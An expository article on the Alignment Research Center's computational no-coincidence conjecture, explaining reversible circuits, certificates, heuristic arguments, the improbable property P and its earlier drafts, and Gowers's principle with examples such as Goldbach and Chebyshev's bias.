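# Computational no-coincidence conjectures: whether every striking structure in a circuit or network has a short explanation

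## Circuits, certificates and the question of whether explanations exist

A computational no-coincidence conjecture is, roughly, the claim that when a circuit (a network of simple logical operations) has a property far too unlikely to arise by chance, some short string of bits can point an efficient checking program to the structure responsible. The best-known version comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests. ARC formulated it in 2023 and published it in February 2025. It was inspired by the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

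The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from trained neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. With random weights, its answers are useless. Training adjusts the weights until the network's loss, its average error on the training examples, is far lower than a random network's. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* treats this low loss as the surprising property that needs explaining. In the essay *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director gives the example of the language model GPT-5.6, which solves a high share of mathematics problems generated at random from a simple distribution. Nobody can work out that share by analysing the model's arithmetic, so the only method is to run the model and count.

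Must such a success have a reason that a person or program could write down? The training history explains where the weights came from, but not whether the finished weights contain a describable structure that produces the right answers. Large networks are too complicated for a precise version of this question, so ARC asks it about circuits first.

### Circuits and reversible gates

A Boolean circuit computes with bits, which are either 0 or 1. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, define it as a numbered list of nodes. Some nodes hold the inputs. Every other node is a gate, which applies a fixed rule to the values of two earlier nodes, and the last node gives the output. An AND gate gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. A NOT gate reads a single bit and flips it.

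A NOT gate's input can always be recovered from its output, but an AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from the inputs 00, 01 or 10. A reversible gate never loses information. It has as many output bits as input bits, and each possible output comes from exactly one input. The standard three-bit example is the Toffoli gate, which Tommaso Toffoli invented in 1980. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if and only if the first two are both 1.

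| Gate | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0 | 1 |
| NOT | 1 | 0 |
| Toffoli | 000 | 000 |
| Toffoli | 001 | 001 |
| Toffoli | 010 | 010 |
| Toffoli | 011 | 011 |
| Toffoli | 100 | 100 |
| Toffoli | 101 | 101 |
| Toffoli | 110 | 111 |
| Toffoli | 111 | 110 |

Each of the eight three-bit strings appears exactly once in the Toffoli gate's output column, so the gate permutes the strings. It swaps 110 with 111 and leaves the other six unchanged. A circuit on $n$ bits made only of reversible gates permutes all $2^n$ strings, because one permutation followed by another is again a permutation.

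Reversible circuits built from Toffoli gates can carry out any computation that an ordinary circuit can, given enough spare wires, because a Toffoli gate can act as AND or NOT. Its third output is the AND of the first two bits when the third input is 0, and the NOT of the third input when the first two bits are 1. ARC's conjecture concerns reversible circuits because random ones seem to behave much more like random functions than random ordinary circuits do.

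### Certificates, NP and coNP

The conjecture involves an efficient checker and a short string, where "efficient" and "short" have technical meanings. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the input's length. A string is short if its length has the same kind of bound. Polynomial bounds eventually grow much more slowly than exponential ones. For a circuit with 100 inputs, $100^3$ is a million, a trivial number of steps for a computer, while $2^{100}$, the number of different input strings, is about $10^{30}$.

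Satisfiability is the question of whether a given circuit outputs 1 on at least one input. Finding such an input may be very hard, but checking one takes only a single run of the circuit. Such an input is a certificate, a short string that lets an efficient checker confirm the answer "yes". NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers all have certificates of this kind.

A different question is whether the same circuit outputs 0 on every input. If the answer is "no", a single input on which it outputs 1 proves it. Questions whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP. If the answer is "yes", the obvious evidence is a table of the circuit's output on all $2^n$ inputs, which is far too long. Often there is a much shorter certificate. For example, if a circuit with a thousand inputs ends by computing $y$ AND NOT $y$ for some intermediate value $y$, those last few gates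 are enough to prove that it always outputs 0. No known method supplies a short certificate for every circuit that always outputs 0. If such a method existed, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists expect that they differ, though no one has proved it.

An efficient algorithm for satisfiability would settle this, because a record of its run on an unsatisfiable circuit would be a certificate. Work from October 2026 made partial progress toward such an algorithm. OpenAI proved that satisfiability for formulas of a standard simple form needs less than exponential time, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proved the same with an algorithm of its own. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly $2^{n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log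 n}}$ for $n$ variables. When $n is large enough, the record of such an algorithm's run is a certificate of unsatisfiability shorter than the full table, but still far longer than any polynomial. The required $n$ is extremely large. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

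Whether NP equals coNP is still open, and the evidence is modest. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a list, drawn up two years earlier, of reasons to think that satisfiability has no efficient algorithm. Many people have looked for one and failed, and such an algorithm would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. The same list cites failed attempts as a reason to believe two other hardness conjectures, both of which were refuted in 2026. A long, unsuccessful search is some evidence, but it has recently been a poor guide for related problems, and the absence of any known short certificate for unsatisfiability partly reflects such a search.

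ARC describes its conjecture as a much weaker relative of NP = coNP, which would require certificates that rule out error completely. In ARC's conjecture, the checker reads an advice string that only has to make the circuit's improbable property credible. The checker may sometimes be wrong, as long as it wrongly accepts only a few random circuits.

### Proofs, heuristic arguments and explanations

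Reasoning that makes a claim credible without proving it is familiar in mathematics, and a circuit with three inputs is enough to show how it works. Take

$$(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ AND } x_3)$$

and ask for what fraction of inputs it outputs 1. One way to answer is to try all eight inputs. Only 111 works, so the fraction is 1/8, and the eight trials together are a proof.

A quicker way is to estimate. Each bracket is true for a quarter of inputs. If the two brackets had nothing to do with each other, both would be true for $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$ of inputs. Christiano and colleagues call the assumption behind this step the presumption of independence: where nothing is known about how two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related, take the average of their product to be the product of their averages,

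$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Here the estimate is half the true value because both brackets contain $x_2$. If the first bracket is true, $x_2$ is 1, so the second is true whenever $x_3$ is 1, which happens half the time. The corrected estimate is $1/4 \times 1/2 = 1/8$. "Both brackets contain $x_2$" is a small example of an explanation in the sense that matters for the conjecture, because this feature of the circuit makes the surprising number unsurprising. Shared inputs can also make an estimate too high. In a slightly larger circuit that Christiano and colleagues work through, treating all gates as independent gives 30/64, but the circuit outputs 1 on only two of its eight inputs.

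A heuristic argument is a chain of reasoning of this type, usually with the presumption of independence as its only unproved step. Number theorists rely heavily on such arguments. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so if "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of primes two apart below $N$, and infinitely many overall. No one has proved this. The same reasoning applied to $x$ and $x+1$ predicts infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes, but one of any two neighbours is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. A heuristic argument is always open to this kind of revision, and the probability it assigns does not indicate which relevant facts were left out.

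A third way to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 is to run it on random inputs and count the 1s. If a thousand random inputs all give 1, that is better evidence than a heuristic argument could offer, because an overlooked relation cannot overturn it. But the count would be the same for a scrambled circuit that computes the same function, and it doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does. Christiano and colleagues call sampling inductive, because it infers unseen cases from seen ones, and call proofs and heuristic arguments deductive, because they start from the circuit's definition. They admit that they cannot make the distinction precise.

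Nor does every proof explain. To prove that a circuit with $n$ inputs always outputs 1, one can check all $2^n$ inputs, and each check will then seem to succeed by luck, so the mystery is as large as before. This is why the length of an explanation matters. As a first attempt at a measure, Christiano and colleagues score an explanation $\pi$ of a fact $\varphi$ by

$$\log \widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(\varphi, \pi) - |\pi|,$$

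where $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(\varphi, \pi)$ is the probability that a reasonable estimator would give to $\varphi$ after reading $\pi$, and $|\pi|$ is the length of $\pi$. A good explanation makes the fact likely and is brief. They do not defend the exact formula, which charges for every step as though each were equally surprising, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that met even their basic requirements for $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}$.

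### Explanations for machines, and three views of the conjecture

Paul Christiano, the first of those three authors, founded ARC in 2021, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of its Berkeley office. Most interpretability research tries to describe the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can follow, whereas ARC wants an explanation to be a string in some formal language that an algorithm can read and use to predict how the network behaves. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, such a string may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person. When ARC calls an explanation short, it means short compared with a table of every possible input, even if no human could read it.

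Researchers disagree about whether explanations in this sense always exist. Some of ARC's colleagues share its intuition and others do not. Three positions recur in the debate.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks the conjecture is true. Its staff accept that any particular heuristic argument could be wrong, but they hold that when one fails, "there is a more sophisticated argument that would let us understand the failure", as ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* puts it. The executive director's essay calls it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. It gives less than even odds to the further hope that finding the explanation of a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The conjecture concerns only whether explanations exist, so it could be true even if they are too hard to find.

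Others think that some things are true for no reason, so the conjecture is false. Mathematics contains numbers whose digits no computation can guess better than chance, although each digit has a definite value. Similarly, a few of the enormous number of possible circuits might have an improbable property with no underlying structure for an advice string to describe.

The formal statement may also not be about explanation at all. The conjecture is that there is a checker that accepts the right circuits, and ARC concedes that the advice strings for such a checker might not naturally read as descriptions of structure. ARC considers the conjecture more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons. On this view, a proof of the conjecture might have no bearing on Gowers's principle, and a counterexample might depend on a flaw in the wording even if there were a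 reason for the structure of every striking circuit.

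## The conjecture and how it reached its present form

The conjecture is about reversible circuits on $3n$ bits, where $n$ is any whole number, and an improbable property they can have, called P. A circuit has P if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. When $n = 2$, for example, the circuit permutes the 64 strings of six bits. Sixteen of those strings end in 00, and the circuit has P if it sends all sixteen to strings ending in 01, 10 or 11.

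The simplest circuit with P has a NOT gate on every wire, so an input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that ends in $n$ ones. Anyone who sees the row of NOT gates can tell without running the circuit that it has P.

### The formal statement

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which reads a reversible circuit $C$ on $3n$ bits together with an advice string $\pi$ and then accepts or rejects, such that:

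- for every circuit $C$ with property P, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string makes $V$ accept.

The conjecture is that a single verifier can meet both requirements. Each is trivial to meet alone, since a verifier can accept everything to meet the requirement about circuits with P, or reject everything to meet the one about random circuits.

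The verifier has to be the same for all circuits, but the advice can vary. For the circuit of NOT gates the advice could be empty, since $V$ could recognise the pattern without it. For a more complicated circuit it might list which groups of gates cancel each other, or which intermediate values always agree. The advice cannot be a table of results, because the table would be far too long. At $n = 100$, $2^{200}$ inputs, or about $10^{60}$, end in a hundred zeros, while a random circuit of the kind that ARC describes has a million gates. ARC suspects that the advice never needs to be more than quasi-linear in the size of the circuit, which means proportional to the size apart from logarithmic factors.

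ARC proposes defining a "random reversible circuit" as one with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, where each gate has three input wires and three output wires. In each layer, the $3n$ wires are randomly divided among the gates. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the $8! = 40{,}320$ permutations of the eight three-bit strings. For $n = 2$, the circuit has four layers of two gates on six wires.

ARC thinks the exact distribution matters little as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well. The choice of gates does matter. A reader of ARC's post pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates maps the all-zeros string to itself, because a Toffoli gate leaves 000 unchanged. No such circuit can have P, so the conjecture would be vacuously true for random Toffoli circuits. Drawing gates from all 40,320 permutations of the three-bit strings avoids this, since seven in eight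 of them move 000.

### How unlikely property P is

To estimate how often P occurs by chance, ARC treats a random reversible circuit as a uniformly random permutation of the $2^{3n}$ strings. This relies on a separate, unproved conjecture about how well such circuits imitate random permutations. Gay, He and colleagues (2025) have proved partial results on this subject in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*.

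There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, because the other $2n$ bits are free. A random permutation sends any one of them to a string that also ends in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. If the inputs behaved independently, the probability that all of them missed would be

$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

At $n = 2$ the left-hand side is $(3/4)^{16}$, or about 1%, and the approximation on the right gives 1.8%. The inputs are not quite independent, since a permutation never sends two of them to the same output, and the exact probability for a random permutation of 64 strings is 0.46%. For large $n$ the exact probability is about 2.7 times smaller than $e^{-2^n}$, a negligible difference when the probabilities are this small. At $n = 10$ there are about a million inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of breaking P, and the probability that none does is about $10^{-445}$.

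The exponent is itself exponential in $n$, so adding one to $n$ roughly squares the probability. P goes from unusual to extremely improbable as $n$ increases by a few.

The true share of random circuits with P is much larger than this, as ARC notes, because some simple structures turn up far more often than $e^{-2^n}$. One can see this by following the last wire. In each layer it enters one gate. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 576 leave that bit unchanged whatever the other two bits are, and another 576 always flip it. The chance that the gate does one or the other is therefore 1/35. If this happens in all $n^2$ layers and the number of flips is odd, the whole circuit flips the last bit, so no input ending in zeros can give an output ending in zeros. The share of random circuits with P is thus at least

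$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 35^{-n^2}.$$

At $n = 10$ this is about $10^{-155}$, which is $10^{290}$ times the chance estimate. For $n \ge 8$, this structure alone accounts for more circuits with P than chance does.

ARC expects the true share of random circuits with P to be exponentially small, but has not proved it. If the share were more than 1%, the conjecture as worded would be false, because no verifier could accept every circuit with P and still reject 99% of random circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post that derives stronger versions of the conjecture under an extra assumption, avoids this problem by requiring the verifier to reject 99% of the random circuits without P. Jacob Hilton of ARC accepts either wording, since the two are equivalent if the share of circuits with P tends to zero. If it did not, he writes, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence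 and ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture.

### When a coincidence becomes outrageous

A small probability is not enough to make a coincidence outrageous, because there may be many opportunities for it to occur. Hilton gives the example of a statement that takes ten bits to specify and has a 1% chance of being true. There are 1,024 such statements, so about ten should be true by luck, and none of those needs a reason. ARC's principle applies only when the probability is so low that luck should produce no examples among everything one could have specified. Hilton says that ARC chose P to meet this standard, so that no circuit should have P by chance.

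Whether P meets the standard depends on how many circuits there are. In a single layer, the number of ways to divide $3n$ wires into $n$ groups of three is $(3n)!/(6^n\,n!)$, and each group then receives one of 40,320 gates. With $n^2$ layers, the number of different circuits is

$$\left(\frac{(3n)!}{6^n\,n!} \times 40{,}320^n\right)^{n^2}.$$

At $n = 2$ there are ten ways to divide the six wires, about 16 billion possible layers, and about $7 \times 10^{40}$ circuits. Multiplying the number of circuits by the chance estimate gives the number expected to have P by luck.

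| $n$ | Gates | Number of circuits | Chance of P | Circuits expected to have P by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | $7 \times 10^{40}$ | 0.005 | $3 \times 10^{38}$ |
| 10 | 1,000 | $10^{6414}$ | $10^{-445}$ | $10^{5969}$ |
| 15 | 3,375 | $10^{22809}$ | $10^{-14231}$ | $10^{8578}$ |
| 16 | 4,096 | $10^{27907}$ | $10^{-28462}$ | $10^{-555}$ |
| 20 | 8,000 | $10^{56033}$ | $10^{-455391}$ | $10^{-399358}$ |

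The crossover comes at $n = 16$, where the circuits act on 48 bits and have about four thousand gates. It is abrupt because the logarithm of the number of circuits grows only a little faster than $n^3$, while $2^n$ doubles each time $n$ increases by one. If circuits that differ only in the order in which a gate's wires or a layer's gates are listed count as different, the crossover moves to $n = 17$.

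Below that size, P is rare but not outrageous in Hilton's sense. At $n = 10$, an astronomical number of circuits should have P for no reason, even though a probability of $10^{-445}$ seems small enough to need an explanation. Still, a circuit drawn at random from those with P at $n = 10$ would almost certainly be structured, because the last-wire pattern produces P far more often than chance does.

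These lucky circuits do not refute the conjecture, although it requires advice for every circuit with P. At $n = 15$ a verifier can run the circuit on all of the relevant inputs, about a billion, and a polynomial bound on running time can allow for that constant amount of work. The conjecture makes sense only as a claim about large $n$, because it fails at $n = 1$ if read literally. The random circuit is then a single gate, and exactly 576 of the 40,320 possible gates (1.4%) have P, so no verifier can accept all of those and reject 99% of the total.

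Circuits could also have P by chance at large $n$ if they were much bigger than ARC's random ones, and the requirement about circuits with P covers reversible circuits of every size. The number of possible circuits grows with the number of gates, and at close to $2^n$ gates there are enough of them to overcome a chance of $e^{-2^n}$. But a verifier may take time polynomial in the size of the circuit, and for circuits that big, the $2^{2n}$ inputs are only about the square of the size, so the verifier can again try them all. The conjecture is therefore nontrivial only for smaller circuits, where the estimate predicts that none should have P by chance.

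A commenter on ARC's post asked why anyone should expect a short argument for a circuit drawn uniformly from all those of depth $n$ that have P. Eric Neyman of ARC replied that ARC had tried this with small reversible circuits, and that the structure responsible was obvious on sight. He didn't say how large the circuits were or how many ARC examined, and he acknowledged that larger circuits might differ. The last-wire calculation roughly predicts this result, since for circuits with $n$ layers instead of $n^2$, the last-wire pattern already outweighs the chance estimate at $n = 4$. The experiment is weak evidence for the conjecture, because random draws find the common kinds of structure, and a single infinite family of very rare circuits with P but no structure would make the conjecture false.

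### Triangles, polygons and permanents

ARC did not begin with circuits. According to the Alignment Research Center, its first setting was counting triangles in a graph, a collection of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Take three groups of $n$ vertices and allow edges only between different groups, which makes $3n^2$ possible edges. Include each one independently with probability $p$ of order $n^{-0.5}$. A triangle takes one vertex from each group, so there are $n^3$ possible triangles, and each is present with probability $p^3$. The expected number is therefore of order

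$$n^3 \times n^{-1.5} = n^{1.5}.$$

The variance is also of order $n^{1.5}$, so the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is of order $n^{0.75}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.01$, a random graph has about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand.

ARC called a count outrageous if it was at least of order $n^{1.75+\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. For $n = 10{,}000$, $n^{1.75}$ is ten million. An outrageous count exceeds the average by at least about $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ standard deviations. If triangle counts followed the normal distribution, the probability of such a deviation would shrink faster than $2^{-3n^2}$, and there are only $2^{3n^2}$ graphs. Hilton describes the same standard for circuits, where the property must be so improbable that it should not occur even once by chance.

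The no-coincidence statement for triangles is that some verifier accepts every sufficiently large graph with an outrageous triangle count when given suitable advice, while the probability that any advice makes it accept a random graph tends to zero. The verifier's running time and the length of the advice must both be at most linear in the number of edges. Without the time limit the problem would be trivial, because a polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles itself by checking all $n^3$ triples of vertices.

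This statement is true. ARC's published hint, which it gives for a more general version, is to write the count as the trace of a product of matrices, and for triangles that idea leads to a short proof. Record the edges between each pair of groups in an $n \times n$ table of 0s and 1s, and call the three tables $A$, $B$ and $C$. The number of triangles is the trace of $ABC$, the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Now split $A$ into its average, which is $p$ in every position, and the remainder $A'$. The average contributes $p$ times the number of two-edge paths through $B$ and $C$, which the verifier can work out quickly from the number of edges at each vertex. The remainder contributes at most

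$$\|A'\| \times \sqrt{|B|} \times \sqrt{|C|},$$

where $|B|$ and $|C|$ are the numbers of edges in those tables and $\|A'\|$ is the largest factor by which $A'$ can stretch a vector. In a random graph the three factors are of order $n^{0.25}$, $n^{0.75}$ and $n^{0.75}$, and their product is of order $n^{1.75}$, exactly where ARC's threshold begins.

A graph well above the threshold must therefore have too many edges, too many two-edge paths, or a table $A'$ that stretches some vector too far. The verifier can count edges and paths without help. For the stretching, the advice gives a weight to each vertex in two of the groups. The verifier multiplies the weights at the two ends of every edge, adds up the products and subtracts the total an average table would give. A large result means that edges are concentrated among certain vertices, which is why there are so many triangles. Random graphs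 almost never have such a concentration, and without one, no choice of weights gives a large result.

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with $k$ sides, using $k$ groups of vertices in a ring with edges only between neighbouring groups. They also extended it to permanents. Each way of picking one entry from every row and column of a square table of numbers gives a product of those entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Its formula is the determinant's without the minus signs, but it is much harder to compute. Computing permanents is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting how many inputs satisfy a given circuit.

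ARC concluded that all of these settings were too limited. The principle held in them, but for an uninteresting reason. In the triangle case, a short, fixed list of tests catches every outrageous graph, so the result doesn't show whether advice could describe the far more varied structures in computations. The permanent leaves little room for interesting coincidences, even though it is very hard to compute. ARC wanted a domain that was simple to define but could express almost anything.

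### Two failed drafts about circuits

Boolean circuits were the natural choice because they can encode a large part of mathematics. ARC illustrates this with the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The circuit reads five numbers $k, p, q, a, b$ and outputs 1 when $p + q = 2k$ and the product $ab$ equals neither $p$ nor $q$. The Goldbach conjecture is then that for every $k > 1$ there are $p$ and $q$ for which the circuit outputs 1 for all $a, b > 1$. A full translation needs a separate circuit for each size of number.

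ARC's first draft of the conjecture was about ordinary circuits with $n$ input bits and one output bit, and it counted a circuit that outputs 1 on every input as a coincidence. The verifier had to accept every such coincidental circuit when given some short advice, and reject 99% of random circuits whatever advice it received.

This draft fails because random ordinary circuits do not behave like random functions. AND and OR gates lose information. In a circuit with many layers of equal width, if two different inputs happen to produce the same values throughout one layer, they also produce the same values in every later layer. More inputs merge in this way as the layers continue, until in a deep enough circuit they have usually all merged and the output is constant. If the gates treat 0 and 1 symmetrically, about half of these constant circuits always output 1. The supposed coincidence is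 therefore common, and the draft contradicts itself by requiring the verifier to accept about half of random circuits and also reject 99% of them.

A better-chosen distribution might avoid such merging, but the draft would still fail, because the verifier could succeed by sampling. If random circuits behaved like random functions, each would output 1 on about half its inputs. A verifier could run the circuit on seven inputs and accept if every output was 1. Every circuit that always outputs 1 would pass, and a random one would pass with probability $2^{-7}$, which is below 1%. This verifier needs no advice and detects no structure, so the draft would be true for reasons unrelated to explanation.

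Sampling also rules out some far more improbable properties. In June 2026 a researcher at the Alignment Research Center gave another example of a coincidence that must have a structural reason: a random reversible circuit that computes the identity, returning every input unchanged. For a random permutation of $N$-bit strings, the chance of this is $1/(2^N)!$. On six bits that is about $10^{-89}$, so the identity is already outrageous at $n = 2$, where only about $10^{41}$ circuits exist. Yet a conjecture about the identity would be trivially true, because the verifier could run the circuit on one or two inputs and reject if any of them changed. Nearly all random circuits would fail this test. A good property for this type of conjecture must therefore be outrageous and one that a small sample cannot detect.

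The second draft met the condition about sampling. It used circuits with $2n$ input bits and $n$ output bits, and the coincidence was that the circuit never outputs the all-zeros string. A random function outputs that string on about $2^n$ of its $2^{2n}$ inputs, so the chance that it never does is again about $e^{-2^n}$. Finding one of those inputs by sampling takes about $2^n$ tries, which is about $10^{30}$ runs of the circuit at $n = 100$. Testing a few million inputs would therefore give a verifier almost no evidence about whether the circuit ever outputs all zeros.

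Ordinary circuits still tended to become constant, and this was an even bigger problem here. A circuit that outputs the same $n$-bit string for every input never outputs all zeros, and so has the property, unless that string is itself all zeros. Nearly all deep random circuits would therefore have the supposedly coincidental property.

Reversible gates remove the problem because they never map two different inputs to the same output. But they also required a change to the property, since a permutation produces every string exactly once and so every reversible circuit outputs all zeros on some input. ARC therefore fixed $n$ of the $3n$ input bits at zero and looked at only $n$ of the output bits. As in the second draft, this leaves $2n$ free input bits and $n$ observed output bits, and the coincidence, called property P, is that the observed bits are never all zero. Violations also remain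 sparse, with only about one in $2^n$ of the relevant inputs breaking P in a typical random circuit.

To ARC's knowledge, this version has neither flaw. A cleverer sampling method might still separate circuits with P from random ones without using any structure, and ARC says it would then want to revise the statement again. ARC aims to defend the informal claim behind the formal one.

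## The case that striking mathematical patterns always have reasons

The informal claim comes from how mathematicians treat unproved statements. Gowers (2023) observes in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that they are almost sure of some and undecided about others, and that they rely on these judgments daily when choosing what to try to prove next. Yet each statement is already either true or false, so it is unclear what "probably true" could mean. Gowers's answer is that calling a statement almost certainly true means judging that there is probably no reason for it to be false.

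Gowers's no-coincidence principle connects these judgments to truth: if a statement could be false only through a wildly improbable accident, and nothing would bring that accident about, then it is true. He doesn't try to prove the principle, but accepts it because his experience of mathematics supports it.

### The digits of π and sums of two primes

A number is normal if every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would among random digits, so each single digit appears a tenth of the time, each pair a hundredth, and so on. Most mathematicians believe that π is normal, although nobody has even ruled out that all its digits are 0s and 1s from some point on.

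Gowers argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias in its digits, and that almost any reason he can imagine would make it visible within the first million digits. When he wrote, people had computed 62.8 trillion digits and found no bias.

The claim about visibility is the weaker part of this argument, as he shows with the number

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

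The first twelve decimal digits of $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ are all 9s, so it looks like a whole number. This happens because it is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers $640320^3$ and 744, and whose later terms are all tiny. So a pattern can have a good reason to last for twelve places and then stop. But for π to fail to be normal, a pattern would have to start after trillions of patternless digits, and Gowers finds it very hard to imagine a reason for that.

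His other main example is the Goldbach conjecture, which computers have checked for even numbers up to $4 \times 10^{18}$. The philosopher Alan Baker, whose argument Gowers discusses, thinks such checks should add little confidence, because the numbers checked are tiny compared with almost all others. Gowers is more impressed by the number of ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes. For example, 96 is the sum of two odd primes in seven ways, and 98 in only three. A model that treats the primes as random, except that they have no small divisors, predicts that multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers of similar size. The model also predicts the number of ways very accurately.

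For even numbers just above $4 \times 10^{18}$, the model predicts at least $10^{15}$ ways to write each as a sum of two primes. If the candidate pairs succeeded or failed independently, the probability that all of them failed would be around $e^{-10^{15}}$, which is as small as the chance estimate for property P when $n$ is about 50. A counterexample $n$ would therefore need a reason for $n - p$ to be composite for every prime $p < n$, and centuries of work on the primes have found no sign of such a reason.

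Under the principle, only departures from what one would expect must have reasons. Gowers credits the number theorist Don Zagier with the idea that many problems in number theory are hard because solving them means proving exactly what one would expect to happen. The Goldbach conjecture, for example, could be true without any explanation beyond the random-like behaviour of the primes. Similarly, ARC's conjecture does not guarantee an advice string for a circuit that lacks P.

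Some surprises have no natural probability. If P equalled NP, being able to multiply numbers quickly would guarantee being able to factor them quickly, which would be astonishing but isn't a chance event. Gowers proposes a broader "no-miracle principle" for such cases, which says that an apparent miracle in mathematics also has a reason. He concludes that P and NP are almost certainly different, because he doubts that such a miracle would have a reason.

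All these arguments also assume that no suitable reason exists, and the main evidence for this is that people have looked and found none. That assumption can be badly wrong, as when the algorithms of October 2026 refuted hardness conjectures that had similar support. In those cases there was a reason nobody had imagined, so they are evidence against trusting a failed search, not against the no-coincidence principle. On the other hand, Gowers gave the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true, and a proof followed in November 2026.

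### Chebyshev's bias

The Alignment Research Center gives its own example of an apparently outrageous coincidence. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run the two kinds are equally common. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that the primes with remainder 3 seem to be ahead in the count. Up to 100, thirteen primes leave remainder 3 and eleven leave remainder 1. The primes with remainder 1 first take the lead at 26,861 (Alamadhi, Planat and Solé, 2011, *Chebyshev's bias and generalized Riemann hypothesis*).

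A lead that long is only mildly surprising. If each of the roughly 2,900 odd primes below 26,861 had been assigned to a side by a fair coin toss, the chance that a given side never fell behind would be about 1.5%. It is more surprising that the advantage persists, because coin tosses would eventually give each side the lead half the time, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The reason lies in the squares of primes. The square of any odd number leaves remainder 1, because $(2k+1)^2 = 4k(k+1) + 1$. The theory of prime numbers predicts an even balance for a weighted count of primes and their powers, rather than for the primes alone. In this count, a prime counts as 1, its square as 1/2, its cube as 1/3, and so on. Up to 100, the squares 9, 25 and 49 and the fourth power 81 raise the total for remainder 1 from 11 to 12.75. The cube 27 raises the total for remainder 3 from 13 to 13.33, so the gap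 shrinks from 2 to about 0.6.

Since the squares all fall on one side, that side must have fewer primes for the totals to balance. About $2\sqrt{x}/\ln x$ primes have squares no larger than $x$. Each square counts as a half, so the expected shortage is $\sqrt{x}/\ln x$. At $x = 100$ this is 2.2, and the actual shortage is 2.

The balance is not exact, because the weighted count fluctuates. Write $\pi(x;4,a)$ for the number of primes up to $x$ with remainder $a$. Then, approximately,

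$$\pi(x;4,3) - \pi(x;4,1) \approx \frac{\sqrt{x}}{\ln x}\left(1 + 2\sum_{\gamma > 0} \frac{\sin(\gamma \ln x)}{\gamma}\right).$$

The 1 comes from the squares. The sum adds one wave for each zero of a function called a Dirichlet L-function, where $\gamma$ is the height of the zero in the complex plane. The remainder-3 primes lead unless the waves add up to less than $-1$.

In 1994, Rubinstein and Sarnak's *Chebyshev's Bias* calculated how often that happens, using two unproved assumptions. The first is the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the relevant zeros lie on a single vertical line. If it were false, some waves would grow faster than $\sqrt{x}$ and eventually outweigh the effect of the squares. The second is linear independence, which says that no combination of the heights with whole-number coefficients equals zero unless every coefficient is zero. The waves then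 behave like independent random quantities, so one can calculate how they combine. Under these assumptions, the remainder-3 primes lead 99.59% of the time, measured on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale is needed because the ordinary percentage of numbers up to $x$ at which they lead doesn't approach a limit as $x$ grows.

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes only the first assumption. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved both the original hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions. The illustrated guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the result holds for every modulus, so it covers remainders on division by 4. The 99.59% figure still depends on an unproved assumption, because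 the result does not include linear independence, a conjecture that *A Wasserstein metric approach to generalized Skewes' numbers. I. Prime number races* (2026) traces back to the 1930s.

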